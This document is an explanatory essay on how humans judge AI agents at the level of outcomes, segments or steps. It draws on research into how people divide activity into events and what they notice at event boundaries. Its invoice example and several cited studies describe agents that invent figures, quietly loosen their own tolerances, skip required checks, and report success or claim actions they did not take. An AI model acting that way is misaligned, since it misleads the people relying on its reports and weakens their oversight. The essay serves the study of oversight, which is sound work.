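# The granularity of human judgment in AI oversight: outcomes, segments and steps

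## What does it mean to judge AI behavior at the level of the outcome, the segment or the step?

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as opening files, running commands, calling other software and sending messages. The people who train and use agents have to judge this behavior. They can judge only the finished result (the outcome), each stretch of the work (a segment) or each action (a step). The size of the unit is the *granularity* of the judgment. Judging smaller units requires more verdicts and reveals different mistakes. When developers train the agent on these verdicts, the granularity also limits what the agent can learn from them.

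### Runs, segments and steps

A *run* is everything an AI system does on one task, from the instruction to the final result; research papers often call it a trajectory. A *step* is one action in a run, such as a command, a click or a line of reasoning. A *segment* is a stretch of consecutive steps that a judge treats as one unit, such as the dozen commands used to find and fix one bug. A judge can assess the whole run or its result (outcome level), one segment (segment level) or one step (step level).

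The terms "outcome", "segment" and "step" describe what a verdict applies to, not how much the reviewer reads. A manager who reads an entire log and then writes a single "acceptable" for all of it has judged at the outcome level. A reviewer judging a single step may mark it as wrong only after reading ten more steps to see where it led.

Runs and steps have clear boundaries. A run starts with an instruction and ends with a result, and software usually logs each command separately. Segments have no built-in boundaries, so researchers must define them, and their definitions differ. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts a segment at a user's request and ends it when the agent declares itself finished, so a long unattended run is normally one segment. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) puts segments inside a single turn of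 the agent, which makes them smaller than most actions. "Segment-level" results in two papers may therefore concern units that differ a hundredfold in size. Psychologists have also studied where people divide ordinary activity as they watch it, and call these points event boundaries.

### One run with four faults

Suppose a company asks an agent to match 120 supplier invoices to its bank payments, check whether any supplier has billed the same purchase twice, and report what remains unpaid. The company keeps its books in dollars, and one supplier bills in euros. The agent takes 40 steps, which fall into five natural segments.

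| Segment | Steps | What the agent does | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather | 1–8 | Collects invoices and bank records, converts euro amounts to dollars | Looks for an exchange rate at step 6, finds none, and assumes 1.10 dollars per euro at step 7 |
| Match | 9–20 | Pairs invoices with payments | Deletes a valid invoice record at step 15 and restores it at step 19 |
| Resolve mismatches | 21–32 | Deals with pairs whose amounts differ | Accepts "rounding differences" of up to 1 dollar at step 21, then 2, 5 and 10, and 20 dollars by step 31 |
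| Total | 33–36 | Adds up paid and unpaid amounts | None |
| Report | 37–40 | Writes the summary | None |

One more fault has no row, because it is something that did not happen: the agent never checks for double billing.

*FinBalance* (2026), a benchmark of realistic accounting work, tests whether models can reconcile bundles of invoices, bank statements and contracts, and whether they flag contradictions among the documents instead of silently resolving them.

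A judge at the outcome level reads the instruction and a one-page report, then gives one verdict. According to the report, 117 invoices match a payment and three remain open. The totals add up, and there is nothing about exchange rates, tolerances, deletions or duplicates.

At the segment level, the same person gives five judgments. To judge the "resolve mismatches" segment, they look at twelve consecutive steps and the list of mismatches before and after those steps. The material for the "match" segment includes both the deletion and the restoration.

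A step-level judge reviews forty entries, each recording one action by the agent. The judge decides whether each action was right and can look back at earlier entries to do so. One action deletes a record. Another, at step 26, raises the accepted difference from 2 dollars to 5, with a short note about rounding.

### What the verdict is for

People ask for judgments of AI behavior for different purposes, and a judgment that serves one can be nearly useless for another.

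In training, the verdict becomes a signal that makes behavior more or less likely. People cannot score every attempt an agent makes during training, so developers often build a *reward model*, which learns from human judgments and then scores the AI system's behavior in people's place. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) distinguishes reward models by the labels they learn from. An outcome reward model learns from a single label, right or wrong, for each complete answer. A process reward model learns from a label on every step, typically correct, neutral or incorrect. Each label applies to the step itself and doesn't necessarily show whether the solution as a whole is on the right path.

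If the company gave the invoice run only a low score for its report, that score would apply to all forty steps, including the careful ones. Working out which steps deserve praise or blame for a result is called *credit assignment*. Zhang describes an agent that makes one wrong tool call at its third turn and then acts correctly dozens of times. If the run gets a single score, training penalizes the correct actions as heavily as the mistake. Labeling individual steps would ease the problem, but *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that such labels are costly, and hard even to define in fields where it is ambiguous whether an intermediate step is correct.

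Ordinary use of agents produces few labels of any kind. Wang and colleagues collected about 152,000 segments of work by coding agents. Only 6 percent had data on whether developers merged the resulting code, and only 4 percent had data on how much of the code survived into the final version. Training requires many judgments, all made by the same standard. Judges' random errors partly cancel out over thousands of examples, but if judges consistently reward a mistake, the model learns to repeat it.

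Approving actions before they happen is different from judging them afterward. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) explains that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, requires users by default to approve each action manually. The user has to answer quickly, since the agent is waiting, and can only consider what has happened so far. At step 15 of the invoice run, an approver sees a request to delete a record and cannot count on its restoration at step 19. The approver also has to decide only whether to block the step, which is a narrower question than whether the step is a good one. Searching the wrong folder is a poor step that nobody needs to block, while a payment to the wrong account may be impossible to take back. Such irreversible actions seem to be rare. When Anthropic had its model Claude classify nearly a million tool calls, only 0.8 percent appeared to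 be irreversible.

A person who reviews finished work has the whole record, can compare the report with the instruction, and can spend an afternoon on it, but can no longer prevent anything the agent did. Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems*, likewise note that feedback after a task does not disrupt the agent but has no effect on the task just completed. The company must now decide whether to pay its suppliers based on the report, send it back, or have someone look closer. For that decision, one sound verdict on this run matters more than a uniform standard across thousands of others.

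So the same rejection has a different effect in each place. Rejecting the report keeps the company from acting on bad figures, but it leaves a developer with only one judgment to divide among forty steps. Approving forty individually harmless actions provides little evidence that the report is right.

Even two verdicts on the same step can rest on different information. In *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), language models judged each step of an agent's run from what had come before it, much as an approver would. Human experts who could see the entire run then checked the errors the models had flagged. A step that looks reasonable at the time may look wrong afterwards, or vice versa.

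### Noticing that something is wrong, and finding where

Detecting a problem means noticing that something in the run is wrong, while locating it means finding the part responsible. People easily confuse the two because in simple cases they do both at once, as when a program crashes and the error message shows the line. Agents often don't provide that information. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) contrasts traditional programs, which raise an error at the point of failure, with agents, which can fail silently and carry on to a wrong or unsafe result.

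Suppose the supplier in the invoice example complains that the company paid only 538 dollars on an invoice for 500 euros. The complaint shows that something went wrong, but not at which step. At the assumed rate of 1.10, the agent valued the invoice at 550 dollars, found the payment 12 dollars short, and let the difference pass because its tolerance had by then grown to 20 dollars. Suppose also that the true rate was 1.13, so the invoice was worth 565 dollars and the payment was 27 dollars short. The agent would have flagged the invoice if it had used the true rate, even with a tolerance of 20 dollars. It would also have flagged it if it had kept its original tolerance of 1 dollar, even at the wrong rate. A judge who must name the one responsible step therefore has no clear answer.

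Real runs present the same difficulty. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), three annotators went through the logs of multi-agent systems. They knew that each run had failed and had to name the agent responsible and the decisive step, which took them 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours. Each annotator was uncertain about 15 to 30 percent of their answers. Often several agents had made mistakes, and the annotators had to pick the one whose mistake led directly to the failure.

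*Agreement* is how far different judges give the same verdict on the same unit. Researchers often measure it with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when judges agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three experienced annotators working independently on failed runs reached 0.72 on which agent was responsible and 0.64 on which step. They agreed less on the finer location, as one would expect, but the gap is modest and comes from only three people. Pisupati and colleagues report a higher figure, 0.78, for an easier task, in which annotators only had to say whether an error that a model had already flagged was real and correctly explained.

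Automated methods show a much wider gap. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 test on logs from 127 multi-agent systems. The best method for identifying the agent was right in 53.5 percent of cases, and the best method for identifying the decisive step was right in 14.2 percent. A newer method, described in *FALAT* (2026), traces how steps depend on one another. It found the decisive step in 29.1 percent of the harder runs in the same collection, compared with 17.0 percent for an earlier method.

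*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that a problem may become visible long after it began, so the common shortcut of blaming the last visible error confuses detection with cause. In the invoice run, the visible error would be the 12-dollar difference that the agent accepted around step 31, about two dozen steps after it made up the exchange rate.

The choice of granularity depends partly on how precisely a judgment needs to locate an error. A reviewer who only has to accept or reject the report needs to know only that there is an error. Anyone who wants to repair the run, or teach the agent not to repeat the mistake, needs to know where it happened and usually why. A judge can flag a real error without explaining it correctly. When the strongest automated judge that Pisupati and colleagues tested flagged an error, the error was real about 88 percent of the time, but the judge also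 gave a sound explanation only about 65 percent of the time.

### Long runs and quick looks

When an agent took only five actions, a person could read them all, so it hardly mattered whether they judged the outcome, a segment or each step. Many runs are still short. According to Anthropic, the median stretch of uninterrupted work in Claude Code was about 45 seconds in early 2026, but the longest one in a thousand had grown from under 25 minutes to over 45 within a few months. By November, some runs were far longer. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng, Najt and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that wrote a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours with no researcher steering it. Machines still judged individual steps, with a classifier checking every command and file edit before it ran and a separate monitor reviewing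 the team's actions.

Reading at that level takes people a long time, even on ordinary tasks. The experts in Pisupati and colleagues' study needed about 20 minutes for a customer-service run and 30 for a data-analysis run, with the suspected errors already marked. The same paper cites about two hours for a run on a well-known software-engineering benchmark, where doing the task takes an experienced engineer about one hour.

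Claude Code users approve fewer actions by hand as they gain experience. New users let it proceed without any manual approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for newer users, so Anthropic does not interpret the drop in approvals as people giving up on oversight. They seem to have moved from judging every step to watching for moments that need a step-level decision. The usage figures cannot show how well they pick those moments.

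Judging only the outcome takes less effort, but a good outcome is weak evidence of good work. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) re-examined customer-service runs by three models that a benchmark had scored as successes. In between 27 and 78 percent of these successes, the agent had violated procedure, for example by misstating company policy or claiming to have done something it had not. A language model made these judgments, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

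Some of the hidden violations are omissions. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes agents that were supposed to use a calculator tool but did the arithmetic in running text instead, in one case adding $248 and $259 to get $507. The sum is correct, so a check of the final database would pass it. Similarly, if no supplier had billed twice, the invoice report's totals would be the same whether or not the agent had checked for duplicates.

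## How do people divide ongoing behavior into events?

Most human activity, like most of an agent's run, has no marked segments. A man doing the dishes moves more or less continuously, yet people watching him can easily say that he scraped the plates, rinsed them and put them away. Since the 1970s, psychologists have measured where observers divide activity, how consistently they do so, and what leads them to use larger or smaller units. The results help show whether a segment of an agent's work is a unit people would pick out themselves or just a convenient block of steps.

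### The segmentation task

In 1973 the psychologist Darren Newtson questioned the assumption, then common in research on social judgment, that everyone who watches the same behavior perceives the same series of actions. He showed people films and had them press a button whenever they thought one meaningful action ended and a different one began. Psychologists now call this a segmentation task, and each press marks an event boundary.

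The instructions let observers decide where to divide the behavior. In *Task and Observer Skill Factors in Accuracy of Assessment of Performance*, a report for the US Army, Newtson (1977) gave participants the example of a person who lights a cigarette and then returns the matches to his pocket. An observer might press the button between the two actions, but the experimenter added that there was no right or wrong way to do this. When someone turns, walks to a door, pushes it closed and walks back, an observer may see several small acts or the single act of closing the door.

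Researchers can still influence the size of the units through their instructions. Under the *fine* instruction, people mark the smallest actions that seem natural and meaningful to them, and under the *coarse* instruction they mark the largest. A *natural* instruction, which Newtson added later, leaves the size open. In the 1973 experiment, the choice between fine and coarse also changed how people judged the same behavior. Those who marked small units were more confident in their judgments of the person on film, drew more distinctions about him, and more often attributed his behavior to his character. Their greater confidence does not show that their judgments were more accurate.

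### How consistently people place boundaries

Newtson had 57 people segment eight films twice, five weeks apart, to test whether the button presses reflected anything stable. The films ran from about a minute and a half to just over three minutes. In one, a woman set a table; in others, a man cheated on a test, cleared a table by knocking the plates onto the floor, or paced about and answered a telephone.

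People who marked many units in the first session tended to do so again in the second. The two counts correlated at 0.76 for fine units, 0.63 for coarse ones and 0.85 for natural ones. These differences were not statistically significant, so the natural instruction was not clearly better, but letting people choose the unit size did not make them erratic. To check whether people also pressed at the same points, Newtson divided each film into two-second intervals and correlated the number of presses in each interval across the two sessions. These correlations were 0.61 to 0.63 under all three instructions.

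Some activities had more stable boundaries than others. When people chose their own units, they placed boundaries more consistently when watching a woman set a table than when watching a woman perform an interpretive dance. People who marked many units in one film usually marked many in the other seven, with average correlations between 0.69 and 0.79.

As Newtson pointed out, none of this shows that different people see the same units. A person can repeat a pattern after five weeks even if no one else shares it. A developer who wants several reviewers to judge the same segments needs agreement between people more than each person's consistency over time.

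Observers agree on some event boundaries more than others. In *The relationship between event boundary strength and pattern shifts* (2024), Lee and Chen had 15 or 16 people mark boundaries in each of ten short movies, and treated a boundary as stronger the more people had marked it. They also cite earlier work in which readers of stories were more likely to see a boundary when more features of the situation, such as place and time, changed at once. If a reviewer divided a run into events, then, there would probably be a few boundaries that almost anyone would choose and many that depend on the reviewer.

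### Small events inside larger ones

If two people use units of different sizes, one person's units could be parts of the other's, or their boundaries could be unrelated. *What's Happening?* (Zacks and Tversky, 1997) reports a test of this with 32 students, who watched films of someone making a bed, doing the dishes, assembling a saxophone and fertilizing houseplants. Each student segmented every film twice, once into large (coarse) units and once into small (fine) ones. On average, a coarse boundary lay 2.5 seconds from the nearest fine boundary, compared with 5.3 seconds expected by chance. People tended to end a large unit where they also ended a small one.

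Zacks, Tversky and Iyer (2001), in *Perceiving, remembering, and communicating structure in events*, found the same part-whole structure in people's button presses and in their spoken descriptions. The nesting of parts within wholes was stronger when people described each unit aloud as they went, and somewhat stronger for familiar activities.

People can divide an activity at more than two levels. In *The Shape of Action* (Hard, Recchia and Tversky, 2011), 40 students divided films of everyday activities at three levels, marking a boundary every 6.8, 16.0 and 42.0 seconds on average. In making a bed, for instance, putting on the bottom sheet is one large unit, which contains spreading the sheet, tucking in the corners and smoothing it. The students had been shown examples of such hierarchies before they divided the films, which could have encouraged them to nest small units inside larger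 ones. But before they heard anything about units, the same students had paged through still images from the films at their own speed. They lingered most on the images at what they would later mark as coarse boundaries, and less on those at finer ones.

The clearest evidence of how many events people see in a longer task comes from a study of industrial work. In *IBES*, Mura, Petersen and colleagues (2013) tested software for turning videos into instruction manuals. One group segmented two films by pressing a button, and another used the software to divide the same films into steps for a manual.

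| Film | Length | Coarse events | Fine events | Steps in the manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing a laptop's memory | 1 min 12 s | 4.6 (3 to 6) | 12.0 (5 to 19) | 6.6 (2 to 13) |
| Assembling a pump | 3 min 16 s | 6.1 (4 to 10) | 18.1 (10 to 26) | 11.0 (5 to 16) |

The table gives averages, with the lowest and highest individual counts in parentheses. The pump film was 2.7 times as long as the laptop film, but people saw only a third more coarse events in it and 50% more fine ones. They were evidently dividing the films by activity rather than by elapsed time. Individual counts also varied widely: under the same instruction to find small units in the laptop film, one person found five and another found nineteen.

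People who wrote manuals divided the job at a level between coarse and fine. Every coarse boundary matched the end of a step in the manuals, and the remaining steps matched fine boundaries. The writers left out the smallest events, such as laying down a spanner. Their purpose was to tell someone else how to do the job, which seems to have limited how small a step was worth separating.

### Event segmentation theory

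The most influential explanation of these results is event segmentation theory, which Zacks, Speer and colleagues (2007) set out in detail in *Event Perception*. They propose that people divide activity into events as a by-product of trying to predict it.

An observer maintains an *event model*, a working picture of what is happening now. The model draws on general knowledge of how such activities usually go, and it stays the same from moment to moment, even when someone briefly blocks the view. The observer uses it to predict what will happen next and continually compares those predictions with what does happen. Prediction errors are small while the model fits and rise when the activity changes. The rise triggers an update, in which the observer drops the old model and briefly takes in much more sensory information to build a new one. Predictions then improve, and the new model stabilizes.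 The observer experiences the stable periods as events and the updates as the boundaries between them.

Zacks and colleagues give the example of a man scraping plates. After he has scraped two, an observer expects him to scrape a third because the movement is repeating, because scraping one plate has usually been followed by scraping another, and because the man apparently means to scrape them all. After the last plate, all three grounds for the expectation fail at once, so the observer's prediction errors rise and the observer perceives a new event.

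To account for nesting, Zacks and colleagues suppose that people run this process on several timescales at once, from a few seconds to tens of minutes. Finishing a plate causes a small, brief error, which is enough to update a fine-grained model. Finishing all the dishes causes a larger and longer error, which updates the coarse model too. An error large enough to update the model of the whole activity will normally also update the model of its current part, so coarse boundaries should fall close to fine ones.

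A computer simulation by Reynolds, Zacks and Braver showed that the mechanism can work. They trained a neural network to predict the next position of a moving human figure, represented by 18 points on the body. The network's errors were larger where one action gave way to another, and it used those peaks to update its internal picture. However, the researchers had joined the actions in random order, which itself made the transitions hard to predict. Everyday activity is more orderly, so the simulation could not settle whether people also rely on prediction errors.

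### Uncertainty and stable context

A prediction error can occur only after something unexpected has happened, but an observer might also notice beforehand that the current event model no longer supports a confident guess. As the man picks up the last plate, someone watching may realize that they do not know what he will do next and start looking for clues before he does it. On this view, rising *uncertainty* marks the boundary.

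Prediction error and uncertainty usually go together, which makes them hard to separate. *Modeling human activity comprehension at human scale* (Nguyen, Bezdek and colleagues, 2024) separated them by comparing two versions of a program that learned to predict human activity from 18 hours of recordings. One version re-evaluated its event model when a prediction was too far from what happened, and the other when its predictions became too uncertain. To measure uncertainty, the program made 32 predictions of the same moment, each with a different random part of its network switched off, and calculated how much they varied.

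The researchers matched the versions to the number of boundaries people typically marked, but never gave them the locations of those boundaries. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is how well people agree with one another, the uncertainty version scored 0.46 and the error version scored 0.32.

Later work suggests that people use both signals. Nguyen, Etzel and colleagues (2026) found in *Multiple event segmentation mechanisms in the human brain* that each version predicted some human boundaries that the other did not. Together, the two versions explained about 20 percent of the variation in where people placed boundaries. Human segmentation has a reliability of only about 0.6, so no model could explain more than about 36 percent, and almost half of that remains unexplained. In brain scans of 45 people watching the films, the two kinds of boundary were also associated with changes in partly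 different regions.

According to a third account, which does not rely on prediction, events form because the context stays the same for a while and then changes to another stable context. Güler, Serin and Günseli (2025), in *Prediction error is out of context*, tested this with lists of pictures, which people sorted by rules such as whether they liked the object or whether it was bigger than a shoebox. Participants then saw pairs of pictures and said which had come first. People usually remember order better within an event than across a boundary, so a large difference in accuracy indicates that memory has divided the list.

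In the first experiment, every sixth picture interrupted the series by following a different rule. Participants correctly ordered 68 percent of pairs from the same stretch and 64 percent of pairs that spanned an interruption, though the evidence for this small gap was weak. The second experiment also contained surprises, but unlike the first, it gave people a new stable context by keeping each new rule in force for six pictures. The gap grew to 12 percentage points (70 against 58 percent).

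The fourth experiment removed much of the surprise from half of the lists by adding a counter that showed how many pictures remained before the next change. If prediction error created the divisions, the counter should have weakened them. It made no difference. The gap was 12 points with the counter and 11 without it.

This is good evidence that memory can divide experience at a change people expect. It is weaker evidence against event segmentation theory as an account of what observers perceive while they watch, because the participants studied unrelated pictures and took memory tests, whereas the theory's main support comes from films of continuous activity. Güler and colleagues also acknowledge that people could partly anticipate the changes even without the counter, because a change came every five to seven pictures. A defender of the theory could add that knowing *when* a change will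 come is different from knowing which picture will follow.

### What the accounts imply for unfamiliar behavior

Suppose someone who has never seen an AI agent at work reads the invoice run from the previous section as it happens. The three accounts differ on where this person will see boundaries.

If prediction errors create boundaries, a newcomer should see many, because someone who doesn't know how such runs usually go will predict badly and update often. Deleting a valid invoice record at step 15 would probably start a new event, and restoring the record at step 19 might start another. The newcomer would then have separated two actions that make sense only together. If nearly every step is a surprise, no rise in error stands out, and the newcomer has to rely on visible changes such as a new file or tool.

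If uncertainty creates boundaries, the newcomer should mark one on losing track of what could happen next. This is likely when the matching ends at step 20, even before the agent does anything new. But the newcomer has to recognize that they don't know what comes next. Someone who confidently expects the wrong thing would feel no uncertainty and would have no reason to mark a boundary beforehand.

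If stable context creates events, the deletion at step 15 resembles the single odd picture in the experiment. The steps around it all pair invoices with payments, so they should stay together as one event. Announcing the agent's plan in advance would also make little difference, since people in the counter experiment divided expected changes just as strongly as unexpected ones. Under either prediction-based account, however, a reliable plan should weaken at least some boundaries. An experiment could test this difference by comparing reviewers who have seen the plan with reviewers who have not.

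In Zacks and Tversky's study, people divided unfamiliar activities (assembling a saxophone and fertilizing houseplants) into about as many units as familiar ones, but their fine and coarse boundaries lined up less well, so the small units nested less neatly within the large ones. This result does not support the prediction that newcomers use smaller units. A person new to agents might therefore divide a run into a reasonable number of segments that fit poorly into larger ones.

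### What makes the units finer or coarser

Observers change the size of their units as they watch. In a second experiment from 1973, Newtson showed people a film of a man assembling a model of a molecule. One version contained 30 seconds of unexpected behavior, and people who saw that version divided the rest of the film more finely. Newtson had predicted this, reasoning that people look for more information when they no longer understand what they see. The result suggests that a person overseeing an agent may read its actions more closely after a strange one.

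In an experiment by Newtson, viewers with the most money at stake divided a film into the fewest units, the opposite of what Newtson had expected. Sixty men watched a film of someone trying to build a tall structure from Tinkertoys, a construction set, within three minutes. If the builder finished in time, some viewers would receive 2 dollars, some 25 cents, and some nothing. Those who could receive 2 dollars marked 12.2 units on average, compared with 22.2 for those who could receive 25 cents and 20.5 for those with no money at stake.

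Newtson suspected that the larger sum had made the viewers tense, and that tension narrows attention to fewer details. To check, he had other people segment films while bursts of noise came from the television. They marked about 35 units, compared with 45 in quiet. People who had to count backward aloud marked 42, so a second task alone did not have the same effect. The explanation is plausible but unproven, because the difference between noise and quiet was not statistically significant by the usual standard and individuals varied greatly.

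The kind of stake the viewers had matters for any comparison with oversight. Their money depended on whether the builder succeeded, not on how well they observed. They were like a manager who badly needs the agent's report to be right. An auditor paid a bonus for each error found has a different incentive, and might well divide the work more finely.

Studies of how expertise affects segmentation have had mixed results. *Segmentation of dance movement* (2015) compared how professional dancers, amateurs and non-dancers divided dance into units when they were not told what size of unit to use. Both groups of dancers used larger units than the non-dancers. The amateurs' units grew further after they had learned to perform the dance, apparently because they had come to see a string of movements as one phrase.

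*Shared Representations in Athletes* (2021) reports a different result for taekwondo. Experts and novices marked units of similar size, although the researchers had expected experts to mark fewer boundaries. The experts agreed more with one another about where the boundaries were. The same paper cites a study of basketball in which experts marked more boundaries than novices when the task called for fine units. Expertise may thus let people choose from more levels and agree more on where the units lie, while the task determines which level they use. If that holds for software, experienced engineers would be better suited than newcomers to judging segments of a coding agent's run, because they would more often be judging the same segments.

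Knowledge has a limited influence on how people divide behavior into events. *Knowledge-based intervention improves older adult recognition memory for novel activity* (2023) reviews earlier work in which people segmented films in much the same way after repeated viewings, when the film ran backward, and when they supported rival soccer teams. Much of the division therefore seems to depend on what is visible on the screen. *Effects of Language Proficiency on Selective Attention Patterns at Segmenting Boundaries* (2024) adds that the soccer fans' loyalties biased their later judgments of the game but not their segmentation. Two reviewers can therefore agree on where the segments of a run begin and end but still give opposite verdicts on them.

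### From films to logs

Almost all of these experiments used films of people, whose movements give viewers cues that an agent's log lacks. Hard and colleagues measured how much the picture changed from one second to the next and found that it changed most at coarse boundaries, where people tend to turn, reach for something new or walk away. In the log of the invoice run, by contrast, a harmless search and the deletion of a record each take up one entry of about the same length.

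People in that study looked longer at the larger boundaries even after Hard and colleagues had allowed for physical change, which suggests that they were following the actor's goals as well as the movement. *Events shape long-term memory for story information* (Smith, Kurby and Bailey, 2023) describes how readers, who see no movement, still divide stories into events. Kurby and Zacks (2008) report a study in which people read two literary narratives one sentence at a time. They consistently slowed down where the story jumped in time or where the chain of cause and effect changed, but only sometimes where the place changed. However, authors write stories to be understood, and they signal such changes with phrases like "an hour later". A log records a new subtask only as another command, unless the agent comments on it.

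The closest parallel to reviewing a log may be a 1963 experiment by Dickman, which Newtson describes. Dickman showed people a film, then gave them a numbered stack of cards, each describing one very small action from the film, and asked them to divide the stack into "happenings". Agreement on the general pattern was better than chance, but agreement on whether to divide or continue was better than chance at only half of the individual points. Dickman attributed much of the disagreement to some people grouping the cards by larger goals and others by smaller ones. His participants had already watched the film, an advantage that the reader of a log does not have.

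The standard task also differs from reviewing in its timing. People must press the button at once, while the film keeps running. A reviewer of a finished run can go back and move a boundary after learning how things turned out. The people who wrote manuals in Mura and colleagues' study worked this way, and their steps still matched the boundaries that other people had marked while watching. This suggests that unhurried reviewers would find similar units, although the evidence comes from 20 students and two films of manual work.

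None of the segmentation experiments described here used a screen recording, a robot or an agent's log, so their figures cannot be converted into numbers of steps. Even between films, the same instruction produced fine events of very different lengths, averaging 6.8 seconds in Hard and colleagues' study and 21.4 seconds in the recordings of everyday activities that Nguyen and colleagues used in 2026. An agent can issue a dozen commands in that time or spend it waiting for one to finish.

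## What do observers notice at event boundaries, and what do they miss between them?

Button presses show where people divide an activity, but not whether they notice more at those points than elsewhere. People might pay equal attention throughout and divide the activity only because an experimenter asks them to. Researchers have tested this by removing pieces of film and by checking what viewers remember afterwards. The answer matters to anyone reviewing an agent's run, because a fault can occur at the edge of a segment or in the middle of one.

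### Cutting pieces out of a film

In an early test that Newtson described in his 1977 report, 20 people segmented nine 30-second films of actions such as a woman cutting out a dress pattern and a man searching a desk. In each film, Newtson chose three one-second intervals that unusually many people had marked as boundaries and three that unusually few had marked. He removed 4, 8 or 12 frames (1/6, 1/3 or 1/2 second of action) from each interval and spliced the film back together.

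Twenty-one new viewers then watched the films and pressed a button whenever they noticed missing action. The films had nine cuts of each length at boundaries and nine between them. The table shows how many the average viewer noticed.

| Length of cut | Noticed at boundaries (of 9) | Noticed between boundaries (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/6 second | 3.95 | 3.24 |
| 1/3 second | 5.48 | 2.91 |
| 1/2 second | between 7 and 8 | between 3 and 4 |

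Viewers pressed the button in the wrong place only about once each over all nine films, so guessing does not explain these figures. Longer cuts were easier to notice at boundaries, but tripling the length of a cut made no reliable difference between boundaries, where viewers missed more than half of the cuts at every length.

Newtson concluded that people perceive each action as a whole. He borrowed the reasoning from language researchers, who treat resistance to interruption as the mark of a perceptual unit. He also raised a simpler explanation, that people may move more at boundaries, so a cut there leaves a bigger jump in the picture. He noted that his films showed almost constant movement, but accepted that subtler physical differences could remain. Hard and colleagues later found that the picture does change most at coarse boundaries, so the simpler explanation may be partly right.

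The reason viewers noticed the cuts matters for anyone who reads logs. If viewers noticed because the picture jumped, log readers have no such cue. If they noticed because they were following what the person was trying to do, some of the advantage might carry over to logs.

In *Spatiotemporal jump detection during continuous film viewing* (2023), viewers also noticed repeated action more often than skipped action. Researchers made a film jump back or ahead by half a second or a full second just as viewers moved their eyes. Viewers missed about 28 percent of the jumps, and they reported jumps back roughly 10 percent more often than jumps ahead.

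### How much a few frames convey

Newtson thought that frames from boundaries, seen in a row, looked almost like a comic strip. To test this, he showed 79 students sets of three stills from eight of the films. Some sets came from boundaries and others from the intervals between them. The students rated how understandable each set was, described what was happening, and said whether the stills were in the right order.

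The students rated how intelligible the stills were on a nine-point scale. They gave boundary stills in the right order 7.32, about the same as the 7.25 that other people gave the complete films, and they gave stills from between boundaries 4.95. They also described the action more accurately from boundary stills, though they scored only 2.29 out of 4, against 1.58 with the other stills. When the stills were in the right order, the students recognized this 83 percent of the time for boundary stills and 37 percent for the others.

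A follow-up experiment compared sets of three stills with pairs. People got 80 percent of the sets of three boundary stills right, but their accuracy on pairs predicted 62 percent at most if they were judging each pair separately. For stills from between boundaries, they got only 45 percent of the sets right, less than their accuracy on pairs predicted. Newtson suggested that people select boundaries that fit a larger interpretation of the activity, so that each boundary helps to make sense of the others.

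Later work supports the idea that viewers favor event boundaries. *Attentional profiles linked to event segmentation are robust to missing information* (2019) found that people looked longer at boundary images even when half of the images in the sequence were missing. It also describes an earlier experiment in which people recalled a film as well after seeing only its boundaries as after seeing all of it. They recalled significantly less after seeing only the stretches in between.

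Seeing only the boundaries of a run could be enough for reviewers to work out what the agent was doing. But these tests don't show whether it is enough for finding faults, because they all measured how well people understood ordinary activities in which nothing was hidden. In the invoice run, the agent made up an exchange rate at step 7, midway through gathering records. A summary made of boundary moments would explain the job well but leave out that fault.

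### Memory at boundaries

People also remember boundary moments somewhat better than others. Newtson showed participants one half of each of six films. After a ten-minute questionnaire, they looked at 72 stills, half of them from the parts they had not watched. Participants who had seen the first halves recognized 70 percent of the boundary frames and 61 percent of the non-boundary frames they had watched. Those who had seen the second halves recognized 76 and 73 percent. About five in eight participants did better on boundary frames, and one in eight did worse.

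In a pilot test two weeks after viewing, 12 people recognized 76 percent of boundary frames and 45 percent of the others. This apparently much stronger effect may not reflect better memory. Every frame came from a film the participants had watched, so a greater tendency to call boundary frames familiar would have produced the same result.

To find out what happens at an event boundary, Zogaj, Bader and Mecklinger (2026), in *How the brain segments experience*, used scalp electrodes to record the brain activity of 40 people listening to short stories. In one story, a character borrowed books from a library and then began either to read, which continued the event, or to shop, which started a new one. Listeners remembered words that started a new event better than words that continued one.

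Those words also produced a larger brain response about 400 milliseconds after they began, which researchers associate with the effort of fitting a word's meaning into its context. Among the words that started a new event, those that produced a larger response were remembered better, as were words in the sentence before them. Zogaj and colleagues take this as a sign that the brain briefly revisits an event that has just ended, which strengthens the memory of it.

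It is hard to tell how much of this effect comes from the boundary and how much from surprise, because the researchers chose stories in which the new event did not follow from the old one. Raters gave these stories 1.6 out of 4 for coherence, compared with 3.5 for the others. When an agent finishes one subtask and starts the next as planned, the reader sees a boundary with little surprise, so the memory benefit may be smaller.

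In *Neural state changes during movie watching relate to episodic memory*, Henderson, Oetringer and colleagues (2025) avoided artificial surprises by showing 54 younger and older adults an eight-minute version of a Hitchcock film while recording their brain activity. They used an algorithm to find the moments when each person's activity shifted from one stable pattern to another. People whose patterns changed more at these moments remembered the film better. Memory did not depend on whether the changes came at the same moments as other people's.

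*PTSD is associated with impaired event processing and memory for everyday events* describes earlier button-press studies in which people who placed boundaries where most others did remembered more afterwards, even after researchers allowed for other cognitive abilities. Henderson and colleagues suggest that part of this link arises because marking boundaries and remembering events both require control of attention. If so, a reviewer who agrees with colleagues on how to segment a run may well remember it better, but training people to agree would not necessarily improve their memory.

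### Weaker links across boundaries

An event boundary can help people remember the moment when it occurs but make it harder for them to connect what came before with what came after. Henderson and colleagues describe an experiment in which people watched a film, then saw short clips from it and had to say what happened next. They did better when the clip came from the middle of a scene than when it came from just before a scene change.

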